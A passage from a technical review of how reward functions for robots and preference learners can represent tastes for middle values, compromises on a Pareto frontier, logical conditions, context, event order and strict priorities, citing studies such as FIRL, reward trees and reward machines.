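The last term is the same for every drive, so it never affects a comparison. The other terms form a weighted sum of v and v², with weights 2c and −1. The learner can find these weights using the same methods as for any other linear reward, then calculate c from their ratio.

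The argument about extreme points still applies, but it no longer rules out middling speeds. With v and v² as coordinates, the possible speeds lie along a parabola. No point on a parabola is an average of other points on it, so every speed is now an extreme point and is the best under some choice of weights.

Bıyık used a similar device for a robot that puts a banana on a shelf. Its speed, its grip on the banana and two measures of where it places the banana are numbers y between 0 and 1, and each has a second feature, y(1 − y), which is highest at 0.5. With weights w₁ on y and w₂ on y(1 − y), where w₂ is positive, the preferred value is

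y = ½ + w₁/(2w₂),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. This pair of features can represent the same preferences as y and y², but it makes the weights easier to estimate separately. If y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with y² is 0.97, while its correlation with y(1 − y) is zero. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) fits a mixture of several linear rewards to answers from people with different aims. Each reward in such a mixture still needs features like these to represent a taste for the middle.

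Adding the square of a feature is enough when the person has one favourite value of that feature, the favourite doesn't depend on other features, and they dislike going over it about as much as going under. If a driver minds going 10 miles per hour too fast much more than 10 too slow, the reward function also needs the cube of speed, or a separate weight for each interval of speed. If the driver's favourite speed changes with the weather, it also needs products of speed and weather features.

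The number of weights depends on which terms the designer includes. Adding only the square of each feature doubles it, but including every product of features makes it grow much faster.

| Original features | With squares | With squares and products of pairs | With all terms up to cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 34 |
| 10 | 20 | 65 | 285 |
| 20 | 40 | 230 | 1,770 |

The number of questions in Shi and Knox's method grows slightly faster than the number of weights. Adding only the squares of features is therefore practical for most hand-designed lists, but a full set of cubic terms for 20 features would need far more answers than one person could give.

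In the mini-golf task, adding the squares of speed and angle as features would let the reward peak at any single shot, so a linear model could in principle find each person's favourite target. It still couldn't reproduce most rankings of all eight targets, because a reward with one peak can't represent high scores at scattered targets with low scores between them. The study didn't test this version, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement in ratings required a Gaussian process.

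### Compromises that no weights select

Squares can help with compromises too. If the features are squared shortfalls from the ideal, the drive at (0.4, 0.4) has a total of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is better than the total of 1 for each extreme drive. But a drive at (0.2, 0.2) has a total of 1.28, so it loses to the extremes. Raising the shortfalls to the fourth power brings its total down to 0.82, and it then beats them. As the power increases, the ranking approaches one based only on the largest shortfall, which can select a compromise however poorly it scores on a sum.

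It can single out every option except those that another option matches or beats on every feature and beats on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, where improving one feature means giving up some of another. Weighted sums can miss part of this frontier. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) explains why geometrically. With two features, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and optimising the sum means sliding that line across the options until it touches the last one. Where the frontier has a dent, the line ends at a point on either side of the dent, never at one inside it.

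Such dents occur in simple tasks. Kalavadia and colleagues give the example of a robot that should take a short path and also stay away from obstacles. One sensible path runs between the obstacles, but it lies in a dent, so no weights make the robot take it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two each yield a single mineral, and the third yields both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, although no prices per kilo would make it the most valuable.

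Dents can't occur if every cost is a continuous convex function of the path, which rules out separate low points with a hump between them. A cost for closeness to obstacles usually isn't convex, because a robot can pass an obstacle on either side and the paths in between go through it. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, state that weighted sums miss some optimal trade-offs whenever any cost is non-convex. This claim is too strong, since two identical non-convex costs involve no trade-off.

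### Choosing at random

Dents disappear if the robot may choose at random and the person cares only about averages. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip and takes the fast drive on heads and the smooth drive on tails. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both features. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in general, a mixture of two policies earns the same mixture of their expected returns. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the achievable averages then form a convex shape, meaning one without dents, with flat faces.

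Researchers can therefore use weighted sums to find a few extreme policies, then mix those policies to get every other useful trade-off, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the same convexity to justify using only linear weights.

The weights can't single out a particular mixture of fast and smooth driving. At equal weights, the fast drive, the smooth drive and every mixture of the two have the same score. At any other weights, one of the two extremes scores highest. A program that maximises the weighted sum may therefore return an extreme policy even for someone who wants an even mixture.

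Averages may also be the wrong thing to optimise. With the coin toss, a passenger who rides once gets either a rough drive or a slow one, never a moderate one. The survey warns that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. The shortfall rule ranks the two options differently depending on whether the designer applies it to average features or to each trip. With average features, the coin toss ranks higher because its largest shortfall is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the moderate drive. If the designer calculates the shortfall for each trip and then averages the results, the coin toss has a shortfall of 1 and the moderate drive ranks higher.

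When a task repeats, alternating between actions can achieve a compromise without randomness. In an example from the survey, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. Alternating between the first two gives a higher discounted total of both rewards than always taking the third if the discount factor is above 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, the totals are about 15.8 and 14.2 for alternating and 10 each for the third action. Alternating would suit the mine owner if the equipment is easy to move and the clients can wait.

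### Weighted-maximum objectives in robot planning

Wilde and colleagues propose that robots minimise the largest weighted cost instead of the sum:

cost = max(w₁f₁, …, w_nf_n) + ρ(f₁ + … + f_n).

Each f is a cost to minimize, such as path length. The number ρ is very small and only breaks ties between options with the same largest cost. The formula has as many weights as a weighted sum, but for any trade-off on the Pareto frontier, there are weights that select it.

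To compare the two rules, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 random weight vectors for each of four planning problems and counted the distinct trade-offs each rule found.

| Planning problem | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Path around two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Driving near another car | 22 | 29 |
| Route on a graph, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Route on a graph, closest approach to obstacles | 6 | 10 |

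Weighted sums already reach most of the available outcomes in the driving problem, which uses the familiar four features, so the improvement there was modest. A measure of how much of the space of possible outcomes the solutions match or beat rose only from 0.95 to 0.97, although the largest gap between neighbouring trade-offs fell by almost half.

The weighted maximum makes planning harder because the score is no longer a sum over time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that nonlinear scoring breaks the additivity this equation relies on, so the best next action can depend on the past. Suppose the score is the smaller of two running totals, and the robot can now add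 either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If its totals are (3, 3), adding (4, 4) is better because it gives a score of 7 instead of 3. If its totals are (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better because it gives a score of 5 instead of 4.

For the same reason, a route planner can't keep only the best partial route to each place, since one that looks worse so far may have low costs where the rest of the route has high ones. Wilde and colleagues prove that finding the best route on a graph under a weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With a weighted sum, standard shortest-path algorithms solve the problem quickly. The difference is much smaller when the robot can move continuously, because the planner can minimise a single number t while requiring every weighted cost to be at most t. This is not fundamentally harder than minimising a sum.

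Kalavadia and colleagues speed up the graph version by repeatedly removing a stretch of the route and replacing it with the best stretch under a temporary weighted sum. This works because the set of possible trade-offs for a short stretch often has no dents, even when the set for the whole route does. On large maps with three objectives, their method took 6.9 seconds on average instead of 84.5, and its routes were 2.7 per cent worse than the best possible. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the time fell from 1,048 seconds to 2.7.

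They also prove a limit on how much a designer can lose by using a weighted sum instead of a weighted maximum. With n objectives and the same weights, the option that minimizes the weighted sum has a largest weighted cost at most n times the smallest achievable. In the three-drive example, the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the limit is 2. The guarantee is weak when there are many objectives, and finding the weights whose sum comes closest to the weighted maximum is NP-hard.

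These experiments measure which trade-offs a planner can reach, and no people took part, so they don't show that anyone wants the additional trade-offs. The weighted maximum also produces some odd rankings. With equal weights and (1, 1) as the ideal, it ranks a drive at (0.4, 0.4) above one at (0.39, 1) because it counts only the largest shortfall. Few passengers would give up perfect smoothness for a hundredth of a point of speed. Raising ρ to 0.05 reverses this ranking and still puts the moderate drive ahead of the two extremes, but a larger ρ can make the trade-offs in the deepest dents unreachable again. Wilde and colleagues leave it to future work to learn people's preferences with such a rule.

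Another option is to compute the frontier and let the person choose from it. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) notes that both kinds of weighting return only one trade-off at a time, and presents a planner that builds up the whole frontier in a single search. A person who sees the moderate drive can pick it without providing any weights. This is practical for a one-time decision with two or three objectives, but a car still needs a rule for choosing when the frontier changes at every junction.

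## Preferences with logical conditions and context

Some drivers like to go fast unless the police are near. Such a driver's options can be described with two features, "fast" and "police near", each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false. On an empty road, the driver prefers going fast, (1, 0), to going slowly, (0, 0), which gives a difference of (1, 0). Near a police car, the driver prefers going slowly, (0, 1), to going fast, (1, 1), which gives a difference of (−1, 0). The two differences add up to zero, so by the contradiction test no weights fit both preferences. The weight on "fast" would have to be positive for the first preference and negative for the second. The weight on "police near" has no effect, because that feature has the same value in both options of each pair.

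A logistic fit again misrepresents a firm rule as indecision. If four-fifths of the questions are about empty roads and the rest are about roads with police, the model predicts that the driver will choose to go fast 80 per cent of the time in both situations, even though the driver always goes fast on empty roads and never does near police.

### Conjunction features

Adding a conjunction feature, "fast and police near", solves the problem. A conjunction feature equals 1 only when several simpler conditions hold together. The feature differences become (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, −1). Weights of 1 on "fast" and −2 on the conjunction fit both answers, and the preferred option scores one point higher each time.

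The same device works for any reward that depends on two yes-or-no features, F and P:

r(F, P) = r(0,0) + [r(1,0) − r(0,0)]F + [r(0,1) − r(0,0)]P + [r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)]FP.

The product FP is the conjunction, since it equals 1 only when both features equal 1. The last bracket is the interaction, which is how much the presence of police changes the value of speed. It is zero exactly when the effects of the two features add.

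With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of values and 2ⁿ conjunctions, counting the single features and a constant. A weighted sum of the conjunctions can match any reward function of those features. The constant is the reward when no feature holds, and each single feature's weight is the change from that reward when only that feature holds. Each pair's weight is the amount still needed to give the right reward when only those two features hold, and the weights for larger groups follow in the same way.

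A linear reward can express any logical condition on its features, but the list of features can become very long. The table leaves out the constant.

| Original features | With all pairs | With all pairs and triples | With all conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,525 | 1,073,741,823 |

The full list is also useless for prediction. With ten features, a person who answers 100 questions sees at most 200 of the 1,024 combinations. Since the weights can give every combination any score, a learner can't infer the scores of the other combinations from those answers. It can predict new answers only if it assumes that most conjunctions don't matter, and then someone has to work out which ones do.

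The original fault can be called a wrong rule or a missing feature, depending on what the learner may add. Adding the features up is the wrong rule for a learner restricted to "fast" and "police near". A learner that can also build conjunctions is only missing the feature "fast and police near", which it can compute from measurements it already has.

### Building conjunctions from demonstrations

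*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, a program that automates the search for reward features. The designer supplies a large collection of simple measurements, called component features, without knowing which matter. FIRL starts with no reward features and alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the algorithm assigns a reward to every state so that the demonstrated actions are the best ones. Many sets of rewards meet this condition, so the algorithm penalises those that differ from what its current features can express. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which means it has a squared penalty and linear constraints.

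In the second step, the program fits a regression tree to these rewards. The tree groups the states by testing one component feature after another. The program splits a group if its states need different rewards and merges groups that don't need to be separate. A conjunction of test results defines each final group, and these conjunctions become the features for the next round.

In the police example, the first step might give a reward of 1 to going fast on an empty road, −1 to going fast near police and 0 to going slowly. A tree that tests "fast" and then "police near" separates these three cases. If the list also contains the colour of the nearest car, the tree does not need to test it.

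Levine and colleagues tested the program on a simulated highway with two artificial experts. Both like speed, but the "lawful" one doesn't speed in the right lane and the "outlaw" doesn't speed near police. The researchers compared the program with two linear methods, Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum margin planning, and with a boosted version of maximum margin planning that builds extra features with decision trees. They ran the boosted version twice, once starting with all the features and once with only the feature for the lowest speed.

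| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: distance from expert's feature averages | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 | 0% | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 | 24.2% | 2.38 |
| Boosted, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 | 24.8% | 2.54 |
| Boosted, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 | 26.7% | 1.06 |
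| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 | 27.2% | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 | 39.3% | 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 | 41.4% | 1.05 |

The most obvious difference is in speed, since the linear methods barely exceed the minimum of 1. A missing conjunction doesn't explain this, because the list included a feature for driving at speed 1, and a large enough negative weight on it would have kept the car above that speed. Levine and colleagues blame the many irrelevant features, which they say hurt the methods that couldn't discard them. The linear methods therefore had wrong weights as well as an inadequate list of features. The boosted version that started with every feature could build new ones from them and still did no better.

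The other boosted version matches the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but in the videos its car sometimes speeds in the right lane, the one thing the lawful expert avoids. Average speed therefore can't show whether a program has learned the condition. The distance between the feature averages is more informative, and FIRL's is less than a third of the next smallest.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), the same three researchers point out that FIRL assumes faultless demonstrations and needs features with discrete values. They replace it with a Gaussian process whose kernel has a separate weight for each feature. An irrelevant feature's weight shrinks, so the feature no longer affects which states count as similar. This method can represent a condition such as "fast and police near" without listing any conjunctions, but a person can read only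 the relevance of each feature from it.

### A prior that favours short lists

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the conjunctions explicit. Each simple measurement can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated, or be absent, so M measurements can form up to 3^M conjunctions. To limit their number, the program assigns higher probability to shorter lists of conjunctions before processing any demonstrations.

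The prior adds the measurements one at a time. The first joins a random number of new conjunctions, α on average. The m-th joins each existing conjunction with probability k/m, where k is the number of earlier measurements already in it, and also starts α/m new ones on average. The expected number of conjunctions is therefore

α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

For 128 measurements and α = 1, this comes to only about 5.4. Another part of the prior switches some measurements off. The program starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes small changes, such as negating a condition or altering a weight. It accepts or rejects each change according to the prior and how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations. Measuring that fit means computing the best behaviour under each proposed reward, so the search requires a lot of computation in large problems.

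The main test was a grid of 32 by 32 cells containing coloured objects. The true reward was 1 for being less than 3 cells from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2. It was −2 for being that close to colour 1 but not to colour 2, and 0 everywhere else. The program found four features:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
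| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, less than 9 cells from colour 3 | −7.29 |
| At least 9 cells from colour 3 | 0.51 |

The first two conditions are correct. The other two are mistakes, because colour 3 has no effect on the true reward, but they are not very harmful. The penalty is about 2.2 times the bonus at less than 9 cells from colour 3, and about 1.2 times the bonus farther away. The true ratio is 2.

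FIRL produced 21 features for this task and earned less reward. Choi and Kim attribute its worse performance mainly to each state having only one of FIRL's features, whereas their own conjunctions can overlap. When five conditions each add something to the reward, representing it takes five overlapping features but up to 32 separate groups. Overlap can't be the whole explanation here, though, because three groups are enough to reproduce this reward. FIRL probably also split states by their distance to irrelevant colours.

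Choi and Kim's program did about as well as the Gaussian process with error-free demonstrations, and better when the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time. On a simulated highway where the expert slows down within two spaces of a police vehicle, it again beat FIRL but did slightly worse than the Gaussian process.

They also applied it to real people, using 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. Its predicted routes matched 48.7 per cent of the distance driven. A linear method with the same model of noisy choice, but only the simple features, matched 46.9 per cent, and Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method matched 42.8 per cent. Changing the learning method therefore made more difference than adding conjunctions. (These scores aren't comparable with the 79 per cent from Pittsburgh, where the trips and features were different.)

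Six of the nine conditions that the program learned from the taxi drivers involve a single measurement, such as a hard left turn, which has the largest penalty. The clearest interaction penalizes turning on a highway, except for soft right turns, which drivers make to reach an exit ramp. These drivers' preferences seem mostly additive, with a few exceptions that make sense.

Statisticians use the same form for ordinary prediction. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) build weighted sums of short conjunctions and consider readability the main advantage of this form.

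### Tree-structured rewards

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns conditions from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which contains a reward. The path to a leaf is a conjunction of test results, and every moment of a trajectory belongs to exactly one leaf. A tree is therefore a linear reward with one feature per leaf. A trajectory's score is the sum of the leaf rewards, each multiplied by the number of moments the trajectory spends in that leaf.

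In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tested such trees on three tasks for a simulated jet: joining another aircraft's straight path, chasing an aircraft that moved erratically, and approaching a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 features. The preferences in 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights came from a formula for the true reward, and no pilots took part.

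The program first scores the flights to make the answers as probable as possible. A leaf's reward is the average score per moment of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there. For example, if a leaf contains four moments from a flight that scores 1 per moment and one moment from a flight that scores −2 per moment, its reward is 0.4. The program grows the tree by repeatedly adding the test that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, then removes tests that contribute too little to justify the extra size. It rebuilds the tree from scratch after every new flight.

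The finished trees had about 20 leaves. Bewley and colleagues measured how much worse a simulated pilot did when it trained on the learned reward instead of the true one. On their scale, a loss of 100 per cent is as bad as flying at random. The median loss with trees was 12 per cent for following, 4 per cent for chasing and 5 per cent for landing. With neural networks, the loss was at most 1.4 per cent, and in the chase the pilot did slightly better than when it trained on the true reward.

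Trees did worst in the following task, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features. A tree gives a constant reward within each leaf, so it can only approximate a slope with steps, and the number of leaves it needs is the product of the number of steps for each feature. Five steps for each of the three features require 125 leaves, more than this study's limit of 100, while a linear reward needs three weights.

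The true rewards for chasing and landing are also sums in which each term depends on one feature. The chase reward, for instance, separately penalizes straying from a distance of 20 and flying below an altitude of 50. None of the three rewards contains an interaction like the one in the police example. The study therefore shows that trees can learn thresholds and rough curves, but it doesn't test them on logical conditions that combine features. It also doesn't include a linear reward for comparison.

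The trees remain readable. In a 17-leaf tree for the chase, Bewley and colleagues could see that the program had found the altitude limit of 50 but not the ideal distance, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. They could also trace leaf rewards back to the answers. Forty-nine comparisons paired a flight that went below the limit with one that visited the neighbouring leaf, and the flight that went below the limit lost every time. Another leaf had a high reward although the target was more than 73 units away. It contained a single moment, from one of the best flights in the data.

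A linear reward is easy to summarise because a reader can calculate exchange rates from it, such as how much extra distance is as bad as one more degree of roll. A tree has no general exchange rates, because a small change in a feature has no effect until the feature's value crosses a threshold, and the effect then depends on the path through the tree.

### Context that changes how much a feature matters

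The police are either near or not, but context often changes by degrees. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a warm one and stay even farther from a hot one. The robot's owner wants it to be safe in all three cases, but the stove's temperature changes how much distance matters for safety.

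A designer could learn separate weights for every temperature. With three features and ten temperatures, that makes 30 weights, and the robot would have to learn them all again for a user with different priorities. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead adjust each feature to its context before adding it up:

R(s) = w₁φ′₁(s) + … + w_Mφ′_M(s), where φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

Each gᵢ is a small neural network that takes the original feature and the whole state and produces a "calibrated" feature. When the stove is cold, the network should give every distance the same value. Once the robot has learned these functions, it needs only one weight per feature for each new set of priorities.

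To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one better satisfies a particular concern, such as staying away from the stove. The person can also call them equal, for example by saying that two steps from a cold stove is as safe as ten steps from a hot one. That answer puts the two contexts on the same scale. An ordinary comparison wouldn't isolate this judgement, because the answer would also depend on every other feature that differed. After training the features, the robot learns their weights from ordinary comparisons.

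In simulation, a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil whose weight, fullness or sharpness could vary. The calibrated features needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as networks trained on several tasks at once. With only five to ten comparisons, they were up to 15 per cent more accurate. These figures exclude the 100 or 300 training questions that both methods had already received. The advantage was smaller when all three features, rather than just one, depended on context. The simulated users' rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes.

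Twelve people then taught the robot how sharpness should affect a utensil's distance from a person, and how context should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions for each feature and rated the versions learned from the first 25, the first 50 and all 100. They rated all three above the original feature, and the version from 50 questions above the version from 25. Using all 100 brought no clear further gain. Some of this improvement may not come from context, because calibration can also change the shape of the distance curve.

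The participants' preferences differed a good deal. For distance from a person, six of the twelve wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven broadly agreed, and each of the other five wanted something different. One rule for everybody would therefore have been wrong for about half of them. Participants rated one feature at a time, so we don't know whether their calibrated features would add up to a reward they agreed with.

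The method also got some simple cases wrong. In the simulations with continuous temperatures and fullness, the learned features still varied somewhat when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that the randomly chosen questions included too few of these situations.

Changing a feature's importance can reduce its effect to zero but can't reverse it. For the driver who slows down near police, a designer would therefore need two features, the pleasure of speed and the risk of a fine. The presence of police would change the importance of the fine risk. This gives the earlier weights of 1 and −2, with "fast and police near" as the calibrated feature.

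### Conditions on order and history

A condition can also depend on what has already happened. A robot that delivers coffee must visit the coffee machine before the office. With the features "at the coffee machine" and "at the office", both orders total (1, 1), so they get the same score whatever the weights. A conjunction of the two features doesn't help, because the robot is never in both places at once. Even a separate feature for every location can't distinguish two routes that visit the same places in different orders.

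Discounting breaks the tie but still doesn't get the robot to deliver anything. If each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, going to the coffee machine first scores w_c + 0.9w_o, and going to the office first scores w_o + 0.9w_c. The first is higher only if w_c is greater than w_o, but then spending both steps at the coffee machine scores 1.9w_c, which is higher still, so the robot stays there.

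A linear reward can rank finished trajectories correctly if it includes a feature, defined on the whole trajectory, that equals 1 when the robot visited the coffee machine first. But the robot has to choose actions before the trajectory is finished, and with this feature, as with the weighted maximum, its best next action depends on the past.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add the missing memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states and changes state when certain events occur. The designer supplies the list of events and a function that detects them. Their example is an office where the robot must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations:

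| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Reaching the office without coffee changes nothing. The reward depends on the robot's history, but the robot's location and the machine's state together are enough to determine it. Standard learning algorithms therefore work if they treat this pair as the state. A linear reward also works again, since "has coffee and at the office" is an ordinary conjunction of the machine's state and the robot's location.

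If a robot has ten errands to do in any order, a reward machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which ones it has finished, and the learner must consider each state in combination with every possible location. Toro Icarte and colleagues also explain that a reward machine can't count without limit. It can represent a preference for at most three stops, which takes only a few states, but it can't make the k-th visit to a place worth 1/k for every k, because that would take infinitely many.

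Designers can write conditions on the order of events in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee rule might require that the robot eventually reach the office and not go there until it has been to the coffee machine. *Skill Machines* (2022) explains that a large class of temporal logic formulas can be converted into reward machines. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds conditions on continuous measurements, which could express a rule such as slowing below a certain speed within five seconds of seeing an amber light. The program must then also record recent measurements.

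Other researchers learn the machine instead of writing it by hand. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) presents a program that learns a history-dependent reward by actively exploring, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the approach to noisy rewards. Both programs learn from existing rewards. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) comes closer to learning what a person wants. A teacher answers its program's queries about which of two sequences of events is better and whether a proposed machine is correct. Most people could compare two sequences about coffee and offices, but to confirm that a machine is correct, they would have to check it against every possible sequence of events.

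## Strict priorities, thresholds and hard limits

Some people refuse to trade certain things against each other. A passenger may care first about avoiding a crash, then about obeying traffic rules and last about a smooth ride, so that no amount of smoothness makes up for a broken rule and nothing makes up for a crash. Economists call this kind of strict priority a lexicographic preference, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then, among ties, by the next.

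A weighted sum lets a gain on one feature make up for a loss on another, but with suitable weights it can still reproduce any strict priority among yes-or-no features exactly. If the features are continuous, no reward function can represent a strict priority among them, whether it is linear or not.

### Weights that reproduce a strict priority

Suppose a ride has three features, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false: it has no crash, it breaks no traffic rule, and it is smooth. If their weights are 4, 2 and 1 respectively, the eight possible combinations score from 7 down to 0, in exactly the passenger's order. A rough, illegal ride without a crash scores 4, while a smooth, legal ride that ends in a crash scores 3.

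To find which weights work in general, number the features from most to least important and take two rides that first differ on feature i. The ride that has feature i should win, whatever the lower-ranked features are. Its hardest case is when it has none of them and the other ride has them all. Its lead is then wᵢ minus the sum of the lower weights, so the weights reproduce the priority exactly when they are all positive and

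wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + w_n for every feature above the last.

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, prove that a linear score can represent strict priorities among features with several levels. The smallest step on a feature must add more to the score than moving all lower-ranked features together across their whole ranges. Clock time meets this condition. An hour is 3,600 seconds, one more than 59 minutes and 59 seconds.

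A strict priority over yes-or-no features works like a checklist. The person goes down a list of desirable properties, stops at the first one that only one of the options has, and chooses that option. *A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) shows that choosing by checklist is nearly equivalent to maximising a utility function. Each extra property doubles the number of classes of options that a checklist can tell apart, so 20 properties can distinguish 1,048,576 classes.

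For a passenger like this, the designer doesn't need a new feature or a new rule for combining features. The learner only has to find the right weights, which may be hard.

### How unlikely these weights look to a learner

Suppose a program starts out treating all non-negative weight vectors that add up to 1 as equally likely. Feature 1 outweighs all the others together when w₁ is more than ½. The vectors that meet this condition form a copy of the whole set, shrunk by half in each of its n − 1 dimensions, so the chance is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Whatever w₁ is, the remaining weights have a uniform distribution again once we rescale them to add up to 1. The chance that feature 2 outweighs everything below it is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁻², and so on down to ½ for the last pair. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of one particular priority order:

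(½)^((n−1) + (n−2) + … + 1) = 2^(−n(n−1)/2).

| Features | Chance of one given priority order | Chance of a strict priority in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 in 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 1 in 32,768 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 35 trillion | 1 in 9.7 million |

If a program represents its beliefs with 1,000 randomly drawn weight vectors, there is only a 3 per cent chance that any of them follows a given priority order over six features. Even if the program is told the correct order of importance, the top feature's average weight across all weight vectors in that order is 0.41, while the other five average weights add up to 0.59. A robot that plans with these averages would give up the top feature to gain the other five.

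A few well-chosen questions can reveal a strict priority. When the order of the six features is known, the program can ask whether the person would take feature 1 alone over the other five combined, then feature 2 alone over the four below it, and so on. Five error-free "yes" answers are enough to establish the priority. Under the starting beliefs, the chances of these answers are 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the chance of all five is 1/32,768.

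But a program that chooses questions by information gain is unlikely to begin this way. The probability of a "no" to the opening question is 97 per cent, so the expected gain is only 0.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for asking which of the first two features matters more. The opening question becomes more informative once earlier answers have shown that feature 1 has the largest weight, because the probability of a "yes" is then 19 per cent. Noise also makes strict priorities harder to detect. If people answer 5 per cent of questions wrongly, then one "yes" to the opening question still has a 62 per cent chance of being a mistake. A designer who expects strict priorities can avoid much of this trouble by giving them a higher starting probability.

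Ordinary comparisons provide little help in telling a strict priority from a weighted sum. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted weighted sums to 51 data sets on subjects from biology to sports. On average, the first feature that differed between two items gave the same answer as the full sum in 93 per cent of pairs with yes-or-no features, and in 83 per cent with the original numerical features. Yet only about 17 per cent of the sums fitted to yes-or-no features had weights that meet the condition for a strict priority. These data concern predictions, but preferences present the same difficulty, because two rules can agree on nearly all everyday cases and still disagree sharply on extreme ones.

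The starting probabilities in the table are a program's assumptions and don't measure how common strict priorities are. Kohli and Jedidi had 69 business students rate 16 laptops that varied in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. They classified 46 of the students, or two-thirds, as using some kind of lexicographic rule. Only 14 used the standard rule, while 28 used a version that ignores some differences, such as that between two well-known brands.

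The two-thirds figure may be too high, because Kohli and Jedidi assigned students to the more flexible weighted sum only when it fitted significantly better. Across all students, the weighted sum ordered about 95 per cent of pairs correctly and the standard lexicographic rule about 87 per cent. The students classed as lexicographic are also not evidence against weighted sums, because every laptop feature had only two or three levels, so suitable weights could reproduce all of their rules.

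### Why continuous features are different

Finer measurements require more extreme weights. Suppose six features each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the lowest-ranked feature has a weight of 1. The next must have a weight above 100, and the top one above 10 billion. With nine such features, ordinary computer arithmetic would round the smallest differences away. As the steps shrink towards zero, the weights grow without limit.

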